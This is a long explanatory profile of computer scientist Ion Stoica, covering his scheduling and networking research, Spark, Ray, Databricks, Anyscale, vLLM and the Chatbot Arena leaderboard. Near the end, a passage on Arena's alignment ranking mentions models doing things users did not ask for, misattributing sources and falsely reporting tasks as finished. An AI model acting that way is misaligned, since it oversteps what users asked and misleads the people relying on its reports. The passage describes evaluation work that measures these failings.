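# Ion Stoica: his research, his companies and his part in AI policy

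## Education, network research and the Berkeley laboratories

Ion Stoica is a Romanian-American computer scientist who works on distributed systems, in which many computers connected by a network are programmed to work as one. As of 2026, he is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, director of its Sky Computing Lab, and executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale, two companies he co-founded, according to his speaker biography on Sched, a conference-scheduling site. The companies made him rich, but he first became known among researchers for his work on how to divide a scarce resource fairly when any one user could take all of it.

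Stoica grew up in communist Romania. He trained as an artist, in drawing and painting, and nearly became a physicist, according to IEEE Computer Society. In Immigrant Computer Scientists' 2022 podcast *Ion Stoica Interview*, he recounts how the Communist Party expelled his mother, a geologist, from college, and later tried to recruit him and kept a file on him. He earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the Polytechnic University of Bucharest in 1989, the year the communist regime fell.

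In 1994 he moved to the United States to start a doctorate at Old Dominion University in Virginia, where he worked with Hussein Abdel-Wahab and taught for the first time. Two years later he transferred to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He finished his PhD there in 2000 under Hui Zhang, a specialist in network quality, and joined the Berkeley faculty the same year. He has been a professor there ever since, with time away for business. *Prof. Ion Stoica, UC Berkeley and Databricks* (2015) describes him as on leave to run Databricks as chief executive.

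### Sharing a processor: EEVDF

An operating system runs many programs on one processor by giving each a short turn, and its scheduler chooses which runs next. In 1995 Stoica and Abdel-Wahab published a scheduling algorithm called Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First, or EEVDF. Corbet (2023), in *An EEVDF CPU scheduler for Linux*, explains it with five programs on one processor, each entitled to 200 milliseconds of every second. Some get ahead and others fall behind, so the scheduler tracks each program's lag, which is the time it should have had minus the time it actually had. A program with negative lag has had too much time and is not eligible to run again until its entitlement catches up. Its virtual deadline is the time it becomes eligible plus the length of its next turn, so a program that becomes eligible in 20 milliseconds and has a 10-millisecond turn has a deadline 30 milliseconds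 away. The scheduler runs the eligible program with the earliest deadline.

The scheme's attraction is that it guarantees a limit on how far a program can lag. *A Proportional Share Resource Allocation Algorithm for Real-Time, Time-Shared Systems*, by Stoica, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues, showed that a program's lag never exceeds one turn if no program asks for more than one turn at a time, and that no algorithm of this family can do better. Under several earlier methods, the worst-case lag grew with the number of programs. Stoica and his co-authors acknowledge that two other groups developed similar algorithms in parallel.

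They built their prototype in FreeBSD. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, adopted the algorithm almost three decades later. The kernel began moving to it in version 6.6, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, which cites the 1995 publication. Linux's previous scheduler shared time fairly, but a program could not get the processor sooner without also getting more time on it. Under EEVDF, a program with short turns gets early deadlines, so it runs promptly but still receives only its share. Peter Zijlstra, a kernel developer, wrote the Linux code, and his first benchmarks showed what he called "a bunch of wins and losses".

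### Sharing a network link: core-stateless fair queueing

A network link poses much the same problem, but its scale makes it harder. When packets arrive at a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router has to discard some. The simplest router keeps one queue, serves it in order of arrival, and discards whatever arrives when the queue is full. A sender that floods the link therefore gets most of its capacity, leaving little for senders that slow down when they detect losses.

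Engineers already had a solution, Fair Queueing, in which the router keeps a separate record for every flow (roughly, the stream of packets from one sender to one receiver). But a router in the middle of the Internet handles a great many flows at very high speed, and it must look up and update the right record for every packet. Stoica (2000) explained in his slides, *QoS Services with Dynamic Packet State*, that "stateless" routers, which keep no such records, made the Internet scalable and robust, while better services seemed to need routers that did keep them. In his dissertation, he tried to provide those services with stateless routers.

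*Core-Stateless Fair Queueing* (Stoica, Shenker and Zhang, 1998) proposed doing the bookkeeping once, at the edge of the network, and letting each packet carry the result. Scott Shenker was then at the research centre Xerox PARC. The scheme works in four steps.

1. An edge router, where traffic enters and flows are comparatively few, estimates each flow's rate r from the sizes and spacing of its recent packets. It writes r into a label in every packet's header.

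2. A core router keeps no list of flows. It holds one ordinary queue and one number, the fair share α. On a congested link of capacity C, α is the cap that would make the link exactly full if it applied to every flow, which is to say the solution of C = Σ min(rᵢ, α).

3. When a packet arrives, the core router reads the label and drops the packet with probability max(0, 1 − α/r). A flow at or below the fair share loses nothing. A faster flow loses just enough to bring it down to α.

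4. The router rewrites the label on each surviving packet to the smaller of the old label and α, since that is now the flow's true rate.

If three flows arrive at 8, 6 and 1 Mbit/s on a 5 Mbit/s link, the fair share is α = 2 Mbit/s, because 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The router limits each flow to that share by dropping packets, without recording which flow each packet belongs to. The first flow arrives at r = 8, so its drop probability is 1 − 2/8, or 75%, and 2 Mbit/s get through. The second loses two thirds of its packets and also ends up at 2 Mbit/s, while the third loses none.

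The fourth step matters when a flow goes on to another congested link. Suppose the fair share on the first flow's next link is 1.5 Mbit/s. With the corrected label of 2, the router there drops a quarter of the packets and the flow gets its 1.5 Mbit/s. With the old label of 8, the router would drop 81% of them, leaving the flow with less than 0.4 Mbit/s.

A core router has no list of rates to put into the equation, so it estimates α and corrects the estimate. It measures the total traffic it is accepting, F, and while the link is congested it regularly multiplies its estimate of α by C/F. If it is accepting 6 Mbit/s on a 5 Mbit/s link, it cuts the estimate by a sixth.

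Because the scheme is approximate, a sender might be able to exploit its errors. In the longer version of *Core-Stateless Fair Queueing*, Stoica, Shenker and Zhang derived a bound on the total excess a flow can gain, for an idealised case with α fixed and no buffering. The bound depends on the flow's top speed and the averaging period, but not on how long the flow lasts. For a sender at 8 Mbit/s with a fair share of 2 Mbit/s and rates averaged over a tenth of a second, it is a little under half a megabit plus one packet.

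In their simulations, one source sent a constant 10 Mbit/s into a 10 Mbit/s link that it shared with 31 well-behaved flows, so its fair share was about 0.31 Mbit/s. It took over 8 Mbit/s under first-in, first-out queueing. Core-stateless fair queueing held it to 0.355, slightly better than the 0.396 of a scheme with full per-flow queues. Bursts of short transfers resembling Web traffic took an average of 88 milliseconds under core-stateless fair queueing, longer than the 46 under the per-flow scheme but far less than the 1,737 under first-in, first-out queueing.

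But hardly anyone deployed it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2021) say in *Twenty Years After*, a paper that Stoica co-wrote, that the method "did not take off", partly because it needed a new field in the packet header and hardware able to do the extra work at full line speed. No single party can order such a change on the public Internet, but a company that owns all the equipment in a data centre can alter the packet format there, and switches have since become programmable. Yu and colleagues built the first working version on such switches and extended it to divide capacity first among customers and then among each customer's flows.

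### Finding data without a central index: Chord

Chord, which Stoica published in 2001 with four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses a different problem: how to find which of thousands of computers holds a given item. The problem was topical because Napster, the music-sharing service, kept a central index, which was a single point of failure, and its rival Gnutella sent every query across the whole network. The method described in *Chord* (Stoica, Morris and colleagues, 2003) does neither. It runs each computer's network address and each item's key through a hash function, which turns them into effectively random numbers, and places the numbers on a circle. Each key belongs to the first computer at or after it, going clockwise. In the paper's ten-computer example, key 24 belongs to computer 32. If a new computer joined at position 26, it would take over key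 24, and no other key in the example would move.

Passing a query round the circle from neighbour to neighbour might take a million steps in a network of a million computers. So each computer also keeps a short table of "fingers", pointing to the first computer at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, up to half the circle. A query follows the longest finger that does not overshoot, and each jump at least halves the remaining distance. A lookup among N computers therefore takes of order log N messages, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The fingers affect only speed. As long as every computer has the correct address of its immediate successor, lookups still reach the right place, which matters in a network where machines come and go without notice.

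Chord finds an item by its exact key and does not search by keyword, and someone could deliberately overload one computer by generating keys until enough of them landed there. Despite these limits, researchers later built on Chord in projects including a shared file system and an experimental replacement for the Internet's directory of site names.

### Conviva

Stoica's first company grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon, where Zhang's group had built End System Multicast, a way to broadcast live video. Viewers' computers passed the stream to one another, so the broadcaster did not have to send each viewer a separate copy. In 2006 Zhang and Stoica founded Rinera Networks with Aditya Ganjam and Jibin Zhan. They renamed it Conviva in April 2008. Stoica was its chief technology officer.

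Broadcasters and streaming services such as HBO and ESPN use Conviva's software to measure what viewers experience, spot problems early, and adjust the stream before the picture freezes. Conviva's report on 2012 covered 22.6 billion streams and found that about 40% of them had stalled to buffer. Conviva had a commercial interest in publishing that number, because it sells a remedy for buffering, but it also had the data. The business also gave Stoica a very large data-analysis problem of his own, and the tools of the day were too slow for it.

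### Laboratories with an end date

Berkeley organises much of its computer-systems research in laboratories that last about five years. Stoica describes the arrangement in *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Several professors from different specialities agree on a vision, bring their students, and try to realise it in that time. He traces the tradition back 40 or 50 years to David Patterson, Randy Katz and others, whose projects produced the RISC processor, cheap disks that work together as one reliable store, and the "network of workstations". The network of workstations was an early cluster, meaning a group of computers, usually in one data centre, that share a job.

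The labs' funding is part of their design. When Stoica arrived, money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, was drying up, and the professors turned to industry. He recalls asking Google for $500,000 a year for four years, an unheard-of request at the time, and getting it. Company engineers come to the labs' retreats and describe what is going wrong in their systems, which gives students real problems to work on. Stoica thinks such problems are scarce. He argues that everyone who gets into Berkeley can solve problems, so students distinguish themselves by which ones they choose.

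Stoica also argues that building complete systems and getting outsiders to use them leads to new research problems. The labs usually release these systems as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse under a public licence. People put a popular system to uses its makers never planned, it breaks in new ways, and the makers are the first to learn what the next research problem is. Some academics object that this is a lot of engineering and not what a university is for. Stoica replies that the alternative is to visit Google or Microsoft and ask what they need, and the problems a company has left unsolved may be ones it does not consider important. His argument is persuasive up to a point, and the labs' output supports it. But a laboratory that gets its money and many of its problems from technology companies will tend to work on what those companies care about, and the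 model has no obvious way to correct for that.

Stoica has helped lead three of these laboratories. AMPLab (Algorithms, Machines and People) officially launched in 2011, though its members had been publishing since 2008. Stoica directed it jointly with Michael Franklin and Michael Jordan. The lab aimed to make sense of very large data sets, and Spark came from its work. RISELab replaced AMPLab in 2017, though some biographies still call Stoica AMPLab's co-director. RISELab aimed to let computers make intelligent decisions in real time on incoming data, and Ray dates from this period. USENIX, an association that runs computer-systems conferences, listed Stoica as RISELab's director in 2020.

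The Sky Computing Lab followed in about 2022, aiming to let programs run across rival cloud providers as if they were a single service. Stoica was leading it by 2023 and still directs it in 2026. If the lab has a five-year term, it would end around 2027, but his 2026 biography mentions no successor to it.

### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, gave Stoica its doctoral dissertation award in 2001 for his thesis on core-stateless fair queueing. He then received two awards for promising young researchers, a presidential early-career award in 2002 and a Sloan fellowship in 2003. In 2011 the ACM's networking group, SIGCOMM, gave the Chord paper its Test of Time Award, which is for work that still matters a decade later. He was an ACM Fellow by 2014, when USENIX's page about him, *Ion Stoica*, listed the title.

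SIGOPS, the ACM's operating-systems group, gave him a Hall of Fame Award in 2015, which recognises influential older papers, and the Mark Weiser Award in 2019, which recognises creativity and innovation in operating-systems research. He was an honorary member of the Romanian Academy by 2023, according to USENIX's later *Ion Stoica* page. His membership of the US National Academy of Engineering, among the highest distinctions for an American engineer, appears in his 2026 biography but not in the 2023 one.

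## Spark and Databricks, Ray and Anyscale

Stoica became known outside universities through two systems, Spark and Ray. Matei Zaharia led the development of Spark, and Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz led the development of Ray, all as doctoral students at Berkeley. Stoica co-wrote the papers on both systems and co-founded the companies that grew out of them, Databricks from Spark and Anyscale from Ray.

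### Spark

In the late 2000s, many organisations with too much data for one computer used Hadoop, a free counterpart to MapReduce, a method Google had published in 2004. MapReduce splits the data among the machines of a cluster. Each machine applies the same function to its portion, and the system combines the results. If a machine fails, the system reruns its portion on another, so programmers don't need to plan for failures.

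The method is slow when a program uses the same data repeatedly, because every MapReduce job reads its input from disk and a program that makes ten passes over the data needs ten jobs. In their 2010 paper *Spark*, Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues described two groups of users whom this held back. People training machine-learning models run the same calculation over the same data many times, improving the model a little on each pass. Analysts exploring a data set run one query after another, and on Hadoop each query took tens of seconds.

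The obvious remedy is to keep the data in memory, which is far faster than disk. But a machine that crashes loses whatever was in its memory, and crashes are routine in a large cluster. The usual protection is to store extra copies or save the program's state at intervals, and both take time even when nothing fails.

Spark instead uses resilient distributed datasets (RDDs). An RDD is a read-only collection of objects spread across the machines of a cluster, with a record, called its lineage, of the steps that produced it. Suppose an analyst wants to study the errors in a huge log file.

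1. The analyst's program names the file, which sits on disk in blocks on many machines.

2. The program defines a second dataset, the lines of the file that contain the word "ERROR", and marks it for reuse. Spark records the definition but does no work yet.

3. The analyst asks how many errors there are. Each machine now reads its own blocks, picks out the error lines, counts them and keeps them in memory.

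4. Later questions about the errors use the lines in memory and skip the disk.

5. If a machine crashes, Spark follows the lineage back. Other machines reread the blocks behind the missing lines and filter them again, and the rest of the dataset stays as it was.

The record stays small because datasets are read-only. A program cannot alter one line in place and can only make a new dataset by applying an operation to the whole of an old one, so the lineage has a single entry for "keep the lines containing ERROR", however many million lines there are. Marking a dataset for reuse is only a hint. If the data do not fit in memory, Spark recomputes the missing parts, and the program slows down instead of stopping.

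Zaharia and colleagues timed logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, on 29 gigabytes of data using 20 machines. Hadoop took 127 seconds per pass. Spark took 174 seconds for the first pass, when it had to load the data, and 6 seconds for each later pass.

| Passes over the data | Hadoop | Spark | Hadoop's time divided by Spark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 s | 174 s | 0.7 |
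| 10 | 10 × 127 = 1,270 s | 174 + 9 × 6 = 228 s | 5.6 |
| 30 | 30 × 127 = 3,810 s | 174 + 29 × 6 = 348 s | 10.9 |

Ten passes therefore took about 21 minutes on Hadoop and under 4 on Spark. Spark reached the advertised tenfold speed-up only after about 25 passes, and Hadoop was faster for a job that read its data once. When the researchers crashed a machine during a ten-pass Spark run, the job took 50 seconds longer on average. They also loaded a 39-gigabyte copy of Wikipedia into memory and searched it. The first query took about 35 seconds, and later ones took between half a second and one second, even when they scanned the whole copy.

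The 2010 system was a prototype that could not yet regroup data by key across machines, which MapReduce does routinely. In *Resilient Distributed Datasets*, Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues (2012) presented a fuller version that ran iterative programs up to 20 times as fast as Hadoop. They also showed that read-only datasets, though they seem restrictive, could do the work of several specialised systems, including one that Google had built for analysing graphs. In one of their tests, a report from Conviva, Stoica's video company, ran 40 times as fast on Spark as on Hadoop.

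The 2010 paper lists Google, where MapReduce originated, and Cloudera, which sold Hadoop, among its sponsors. Their funding did not stop the Berkeley laboratory from building a replacement for Hadoop, Cloudera's main product.

### Databricks

Seven people from the Berkeley project founded Databricks in 2013: Ali Ghodsi, Andy Konwinski, Ion Stoica, Arsalan Tavakoli-Shiraji, Patrick Wendell, Reynold Xin and Matei Zaharia. Stoica was chief executive until January 2016, when Ghodsi took over, and has been executive chairman since.

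In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Stoica attributes Databricks' success to pursuing two aims together, making Spark win and making Databricks the best place to run it. Databricks needed Spark to have a great many users because Spark was free, and only a small share of the users of free software ever pay for anything. Stoica also gives a good deal of credit to a partnership with Microsoft, which brought Databricks to Microsoft's cloud customers.

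Anyone can download Spark, but then they have to rent machines, install the software, tune it, secure it and fix it when it breaks. Databricks does this for its customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Databricks charges customers based on how much processing power they use, how long they use it and their service tier.

The company has since moved well beyond Spark. According to Databricks (2026), annualized revenue is over $1.5 billion for its data-warehousing product, which companies use to run business reports, and over $100 million for a newer database for AI agents. Databricks also sells Genie, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own data, and a gateway that lets customers use AI models from several suppliers and control what they spend. Total annualized revenue is over $7 billion, up more than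 80% on the year before. Over 1,000 customers spend at an annual rate of at least $1 million, and over 100 of them at least $10 million, so together they must account for at least $1.9 billion, over a quarter of the total.

Databricks' valuation rose from $62 billion at the start of 2025 to $134 billion at the end, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 the company raised $5 billion at a valuation of $190 billion, slightly above the $188 billion that the press had reported in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, puts this at roughly 27 times revenue, against about 23 times for its listed rival Snowflake. She warns that the two multiples use different measures of revenue. Databricks' figure projects current sales over a full year, which favors a fast-growing company, while Snowflake's uses the past twelve months.

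By November, Databricks was in talks to raise money again. Faisal (2026), in *Databricks in Talks to Raise Up to $3 Billion*, relays a Bloomberg report of 2 December that the round would value the company at $232 billion before the new money. Investors had not signed, so $190 billion remains the latest valuation at which anyone is known to have invested.

Ghodsi keeps putting off a stock-market listing. Asked in December 2025 whether it would happen in 2026, he said "Maybe". He later called 2026 a terrible year to list, and in June he was signalling 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Databricks in talks to raise at up to $175bn valuation*). By November he was giving no date. "We will go public," he said on the *All-In* podcast, but he thought AI's ups and downs made a listing too distracting for now (Dina, 2026, *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*). Databricks can wait as long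 as private investors keep offering it billions at rising prices.

### Ray

Spark suits work in which every machine does the same thing to its share of the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is much less regular. The program follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. To improve the policy, it tries the current version in many simulations, trains on the results, and starts again with the new version.

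*Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) explains why this was hard to run on a cluster. Simulating a chess move takes a few milliseconds, while simulating a drive by a self-driving car may take minutes. Simulations usually run on ordinary processors and training on graphics processors (GPUs). The results of simulations that finish early may determine whether the program needs to run more. Some parts of the program also have state, meaning they must keep information between steps, such as the position in a game or a half-trained model.

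The number of steps is also a problem. A cluster of 200 machines with 32 processor cores each, running 5-millisecond steps, completes 1.28 million steps a second, and a scheduler has to assign each one to a machine. Spark's central scheduler takes tens of milliseconds to place a piece of work, which hardly matters for a job that lasts minutes but is several times the length of a 5-millisecond step. Research groups had been writing one-off systems for each reinforcement-learning project, and each group had to solve scheduling and crash recovery again.

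Ray lets a programmer write such a program in ordinary Python with two building blocks, tasks and actors. A task is a function that keeps no state between calls. Its output depends only on its inputs, so Ray can run it on any machine in the cluster and rerun it after a crash. An actor is a process that keeps its state from one call to the next and handles its calls one at a time. Calling either one immediately returns a future, a placeholder for the result, so the program can continue and collect the result later. The program can also use whichever results arrive first, without waiting for the slowest simulation.

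In the paper's example, ten actors each hold a simulator. In every round, all ten try out the current policy, and a task then uses their combined results to improve it. Over 100 rounds, the program runs 1,000 simulations. It needs actors for the simulators because setting up a new one for every trial would waste time. The update can run as a task, since it receives everything it needs as input.

Ray can send a task to the machine that already holds its data, but an actor stays on one machine, so its data must be sent there. Crashes also do more damage to actors. Ray extends Spark's idea of lineage to actors by recording the order of the calls each one received, so it can rebuild a lost actor by replaying them. Replaying a long history is slow, so programmers can have an actor save its state from time to time. In one test, this cut the number of calls to replay from 10,000 to 500.

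Ray's scheduler works from the bottom up. Each machine has its own local scheduler, and new tasks go there first. The local scheduler runs a task on the spot unless the machine's queue is too long or the machine lacks something the task needs, such as a GPU. Only then does it pass the task to a global scheduler, which picks the machine with the shortest estimated wait:

wait = (tasks in the queue × average task time) + (size of the inputs to fetch ÷ network speed)

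Suppose one machine already holds a task's 100-megabyte input but has 40 tasks queued at 5 milliseconds each, a wait of 200 milliseconds. A second machine has 4 tasks queued but would have to fetch the input at a gigabyte a second, so the task would wait 20 milliseconds for the queue and 100 for the transfer. The global scheduler picks the second machine because its total wait, 120 milliseconds, is shorter.

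Most tasks never reach the global scheduler, so it rarely becomes a bottleneck. If it does, operators can start more copies of it, because the schedulers keep no permanent records. Ray keeps the lineage and location of every piece of data in a separate store, spread over several machines with backup copies.

Ray passed a million tasks a second on 60 machines and 1.8 million on 100, and finished 100 million tasks in 54 seconds. These tasks did no work and did not depend on one another, so the figures measure how fast Ray can hand out tasks, and Moritz and colleagues accept that many real programs will scale less well. Another of their experiments is more relevant to practical use. They had 16 machines add up a large set of numbers together, an operation repeated many times when training a model across machines, and added a delay to each step. A few extra milliseconds nearly halved the speed,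 and a scheduler as slow as Spark's would have made the method impractical.

Ray turned out to suit the use of reinforcement learning to improve language models, which hardly existed when its makers designed it. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers of unpredictable length, another program scores them, and a third updates the model. This again mixes short and long steps on different hardware, with a large model to keep in memory. OpenAI uses Ray to train its models, according to the business site Dynamic Business, which also lists Uber and Canva as users. Since October 2025 Ray has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that also looks after PyTorch, a leading library for building neural networks.

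### Anyscale

Stoica and his former AMPLab co-director Michael Jordan founded Anyscale in 2019 with Nishihara and Moritz. The company raised about $260 million in four rounds between 2019 and 2022, according to Fundbat's *Anyscale*. Stoica is executive chairman, as he is at Databricks. Nishihara was the first chief executive, and Keerti Melkote holds the job as of 2026.

Anyscale sells Ray as a managed service. The company says customers can use its platform to prepare data, train models and run them on more than one cloud, and that the platform keeps GPUs busy. Idle GPUs are a large cost for AI companies, so even engineers who could run Ray themselves have a reason to buy the service.

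In July 2026 Nscale, a London company that runs data centres for AI, agreed to buy Anyscale. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the price at about $1.65 billion. According to CFi.CN's *Nscale拟16.5亿美元收购AI软件商Anyscale* (2026), Anyscale is to keep its brand, its roughly 200 staff are to join Nscale, and the deal is due to close in the second half of the year. Nscale filed to go public in September, according to Deutscher's *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026).

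The sale price is more than six times what investors had put into Anyscale, but less than a hundredth of Databricks' valuation. Databricks started six years earlier and used the time to build products that do not depend on Spark's popularity. Anyscale's business was still mainly Ray when it agreed to the sale.

### Charging for free software

Critics object that such companies profit by holding back their free software. A firm that leads the development of a free program and sells a better version has a reason to leave the free one a little inconvenient. Databricks does sell features that free Spark lacks. Sacra notes that its more expensive tiers add security and governance features, which large companies can hardly do without. The objection is harder to answer on speed, because Databricks' fastest engine, Photon, replaces part of Spark with proprietary code, so people who use only the free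 version get slower queries.

A company can take this only so far. Spark belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, and its licence lets anyone sell a competing service, as Amazon and Google do. If Databricks neglected the free version, it would damage the product that attracts its customers and give its rivals an opportunity. Competition has also pushed the company to give more away. It reserved some features of Delta Lake, its storage system, for paying customers until 2022, then made them all free as Iceberg, a free rival, was becoming more popular.

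The objection is right about the incentive, but the free versions of Spark and Ray are complete enough for large companies to run their businesses on. Foundation ownership is only a partial safeguard. A foundation can stop a company from taking a project private, but it does not pay most of the engineers, and whoever pays them has a large say in which features they write.

### Stoica's fortune

In *Mutarea pe piața AI pregătită de compania fondată de cei mai bogați*, Coșlea (June 2026) described Databricks' founders as the richest Romanians in Forbes's ranking, ahead of Ion Țiriac, a tennis player turned businessman, and Dragoș Pavăl, who built a DIY store chain. Zaharia, like Stoica, was born in Romania. Stoica donated to Berkeley in 2021.

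Most of this wealth is on paper, because Databricks' shares do not trade on a stock exchange. At the August 2026 price, one per cent of the company was worth $1.9 billion, up from $620 million at the start of 2025.

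## The Sky Computing Lab and LMArena

Stoica's Sky Computing Lab tries to give each user access to many cloud suppliers. A company that has set up its work on Amazon's cloud can't easily move it to Google's, even when Google is cheaper or has machines to spare. *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022) proposed putting a layer of software, an "intercloud broker", between customers and clouds. The customer sends the broker a job with a description of what it needs, and the broker chooses which clouds will run the job's parts and manages the work. The paper argued that this was technically well within reach but far from inevitable. It would need an open market, some protection against predatory pricing and collusion, and a few "killer apps" to bring in users.

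### SkyPilot

The lab's open-source broker is SkyPilot. *Final Report for CHESS* (2024), on a project that combined cloud and high-performance computing for science, describes how it is used. The user states what the job requires, such as a certain kind of GPU, and whether to minimise time or cost. SkyPilot checks a database of prices and availability in each region of each cloud, then launches the job in the most suitable one. It can also move a long job to another region or provider partway through, which is useful with "spot" machines, the spare capacity that clouds rent out cheaply and may take back at short notice.

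AI seems to be the application most likely to drive demand for sky computing. Dina (2026) writes in *SkyPilot raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI compute* that GPUs are so scarce that AI teams now call five or ten providers on their first day and then struggle to use the machines together. In July 2026 SkyPilot, a company named after the software, announced a $20 million seed round led by Lux Capital. Its team includes Zongheng Yang, Stoica and Scott Shenker, who was Stoica's co-author on core-stateless fair queueing. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, is among the investors. The company says it gets over 10% more use out of a customer's GPUs, which would save $10 million a year for a customer spending $100 million. That figure is part of a sales pitch, but GPU supply is in fact scattered across providers.

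### vLLM

Another of the lab's projects, vLLM, reduces the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model generates one token, or word fragment, at a time. To avoid redoing its calculations for the whole conversation at every token, it saves intermediate results in a part of the GPU's memory called the KV cache. The cache grows with the conversation, and a GPU serves many conversations at once, so memory often limits how many it can handle. Earlier systems kept each conversation's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, they reserved more memory than most answers needed.

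PagedAttention, the method behind vLLM, is based on a technique from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, each holding a fixed number of tokens, and puts them wherever there is room. Suppose a GPU has space for 16,000 tokens and the server reserves 2,000 per conversation. It can hold only eight conversations at once, even if most end after 500 tokens. With blocks of 16 tokens, a 500-token conversation takes up space for 512, so 31 such conversations fit. Conversations that begin with the same text can also share blocks. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) reported two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems, with no effect on accuracy.

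In January 2026 vLLM's maintainers launched a company, Inferact, with $150 million in seed funding at an $800 million valuation. Stoica is on the founding team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026), and he signed the launch announcement, *Inferact Launched* (2026), by Mo, Kwon and colleagues, as a founding member. But the venture firm Lightspeed, on its page *Inferact*, lists only Simon Mo, Woosuk Kwon, Kaichao You and Roger Wang as the company's leadership, so Stoica seems to be a founding member without a management post.

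His link to vLLM's main open-source rival, SGLang, is weaker. RadixArk, the company formed around SGLang, names Ying Sheng and Banghua Zhu as its founders, both of whom worked with Stoica on Chatbot Arena. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) reports that Databricks invested in the round, but there is no sign that Stoica has a formal role at the company.

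### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The laboratory's best-known product is the ranking of AI models on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare models for free. A few Berkeley students in a research collective called LMSYS opened the site in 2023. Most tests of language models at the time used a fixed set of questions, which the models may already have seen because they train on much of the Internet. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its visitors. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Stoica co-wrote, describes the method.

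1. A visitor types a prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B".

2. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".

3. The site reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before this count towards the ranking, so a famous name gives a model no advantage.

4. The site's software turns all the votes into one score per model.

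Simply counting wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, and ties are left aside, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and the software looks for the scores that best fit all the votes. Say A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%. A 200-point lead means 76% and a 10-point lead only 51%. Models near each other on the leaderboard are therefore close to a coin toss.

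The formula can also compare models that have never been matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This assumes that people's preferences rank the models in a single order, but people could prefer A to B for its style, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity. The method also assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample, which critics later focused on.

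### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer someone liked better. People often ask about things they do not know, so a confident wrong answer can beat a hesitant right one. Someone who wants help with something dangerous also has reason to vote against a model that refuses. The votes are still some guide to quality, since Chiang and colleagues found, in a study of over 240,000 of them, that the crowd agreed well with expert raters, although the experts were also expressing preferences.

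Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length also tend to do better. LMArena offers "style control", a version of the ranking meant to filter out the effect of formatting. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious of the leaderboard for other reasons. The Decoder reports that he saw a Gemini model far ahead in first place although it had done worse when he used it, and small models with little knowledge of the world near the top.

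*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, more than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This conclusion is plausible for short chats but less true of the site's newer Agent Mode, which LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes in *$100M in eight months* (2026) as a way to measure completed tasks and hallucinations in longer work.

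Scores are also purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, so the ranking alone can't show whether AI as a whole is improving. The judges also change, and if everyone becomes harder to please, a model can lose favour without having changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site's votes to study rising human standards, which is possible because many models on the site are fixed versions that the public judges for months.

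LMArena has added separate tests for some model behaviors that user votes don't capture. In March 2026 the company published results for over 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises, and the share of answers that clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91%. In October it added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that a task is finished, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

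### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena moved from LMSYS to its own website in September 2024, and in April 2025 its makers announced a company, LMArena. Some of them had graduated and wanted to keep working on the project, and they needed money to rebuild a site that users called "janky". LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider. It said it had not fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation.

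Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Stoica founded the company, and Stoica had advised the project before it incorporated, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Chiang is chief technology officer and Stoica chairman. The company changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

| Date | Round | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million seed | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | – |
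| January 2026 | $150 million Series A | Felicis, UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million Series B | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

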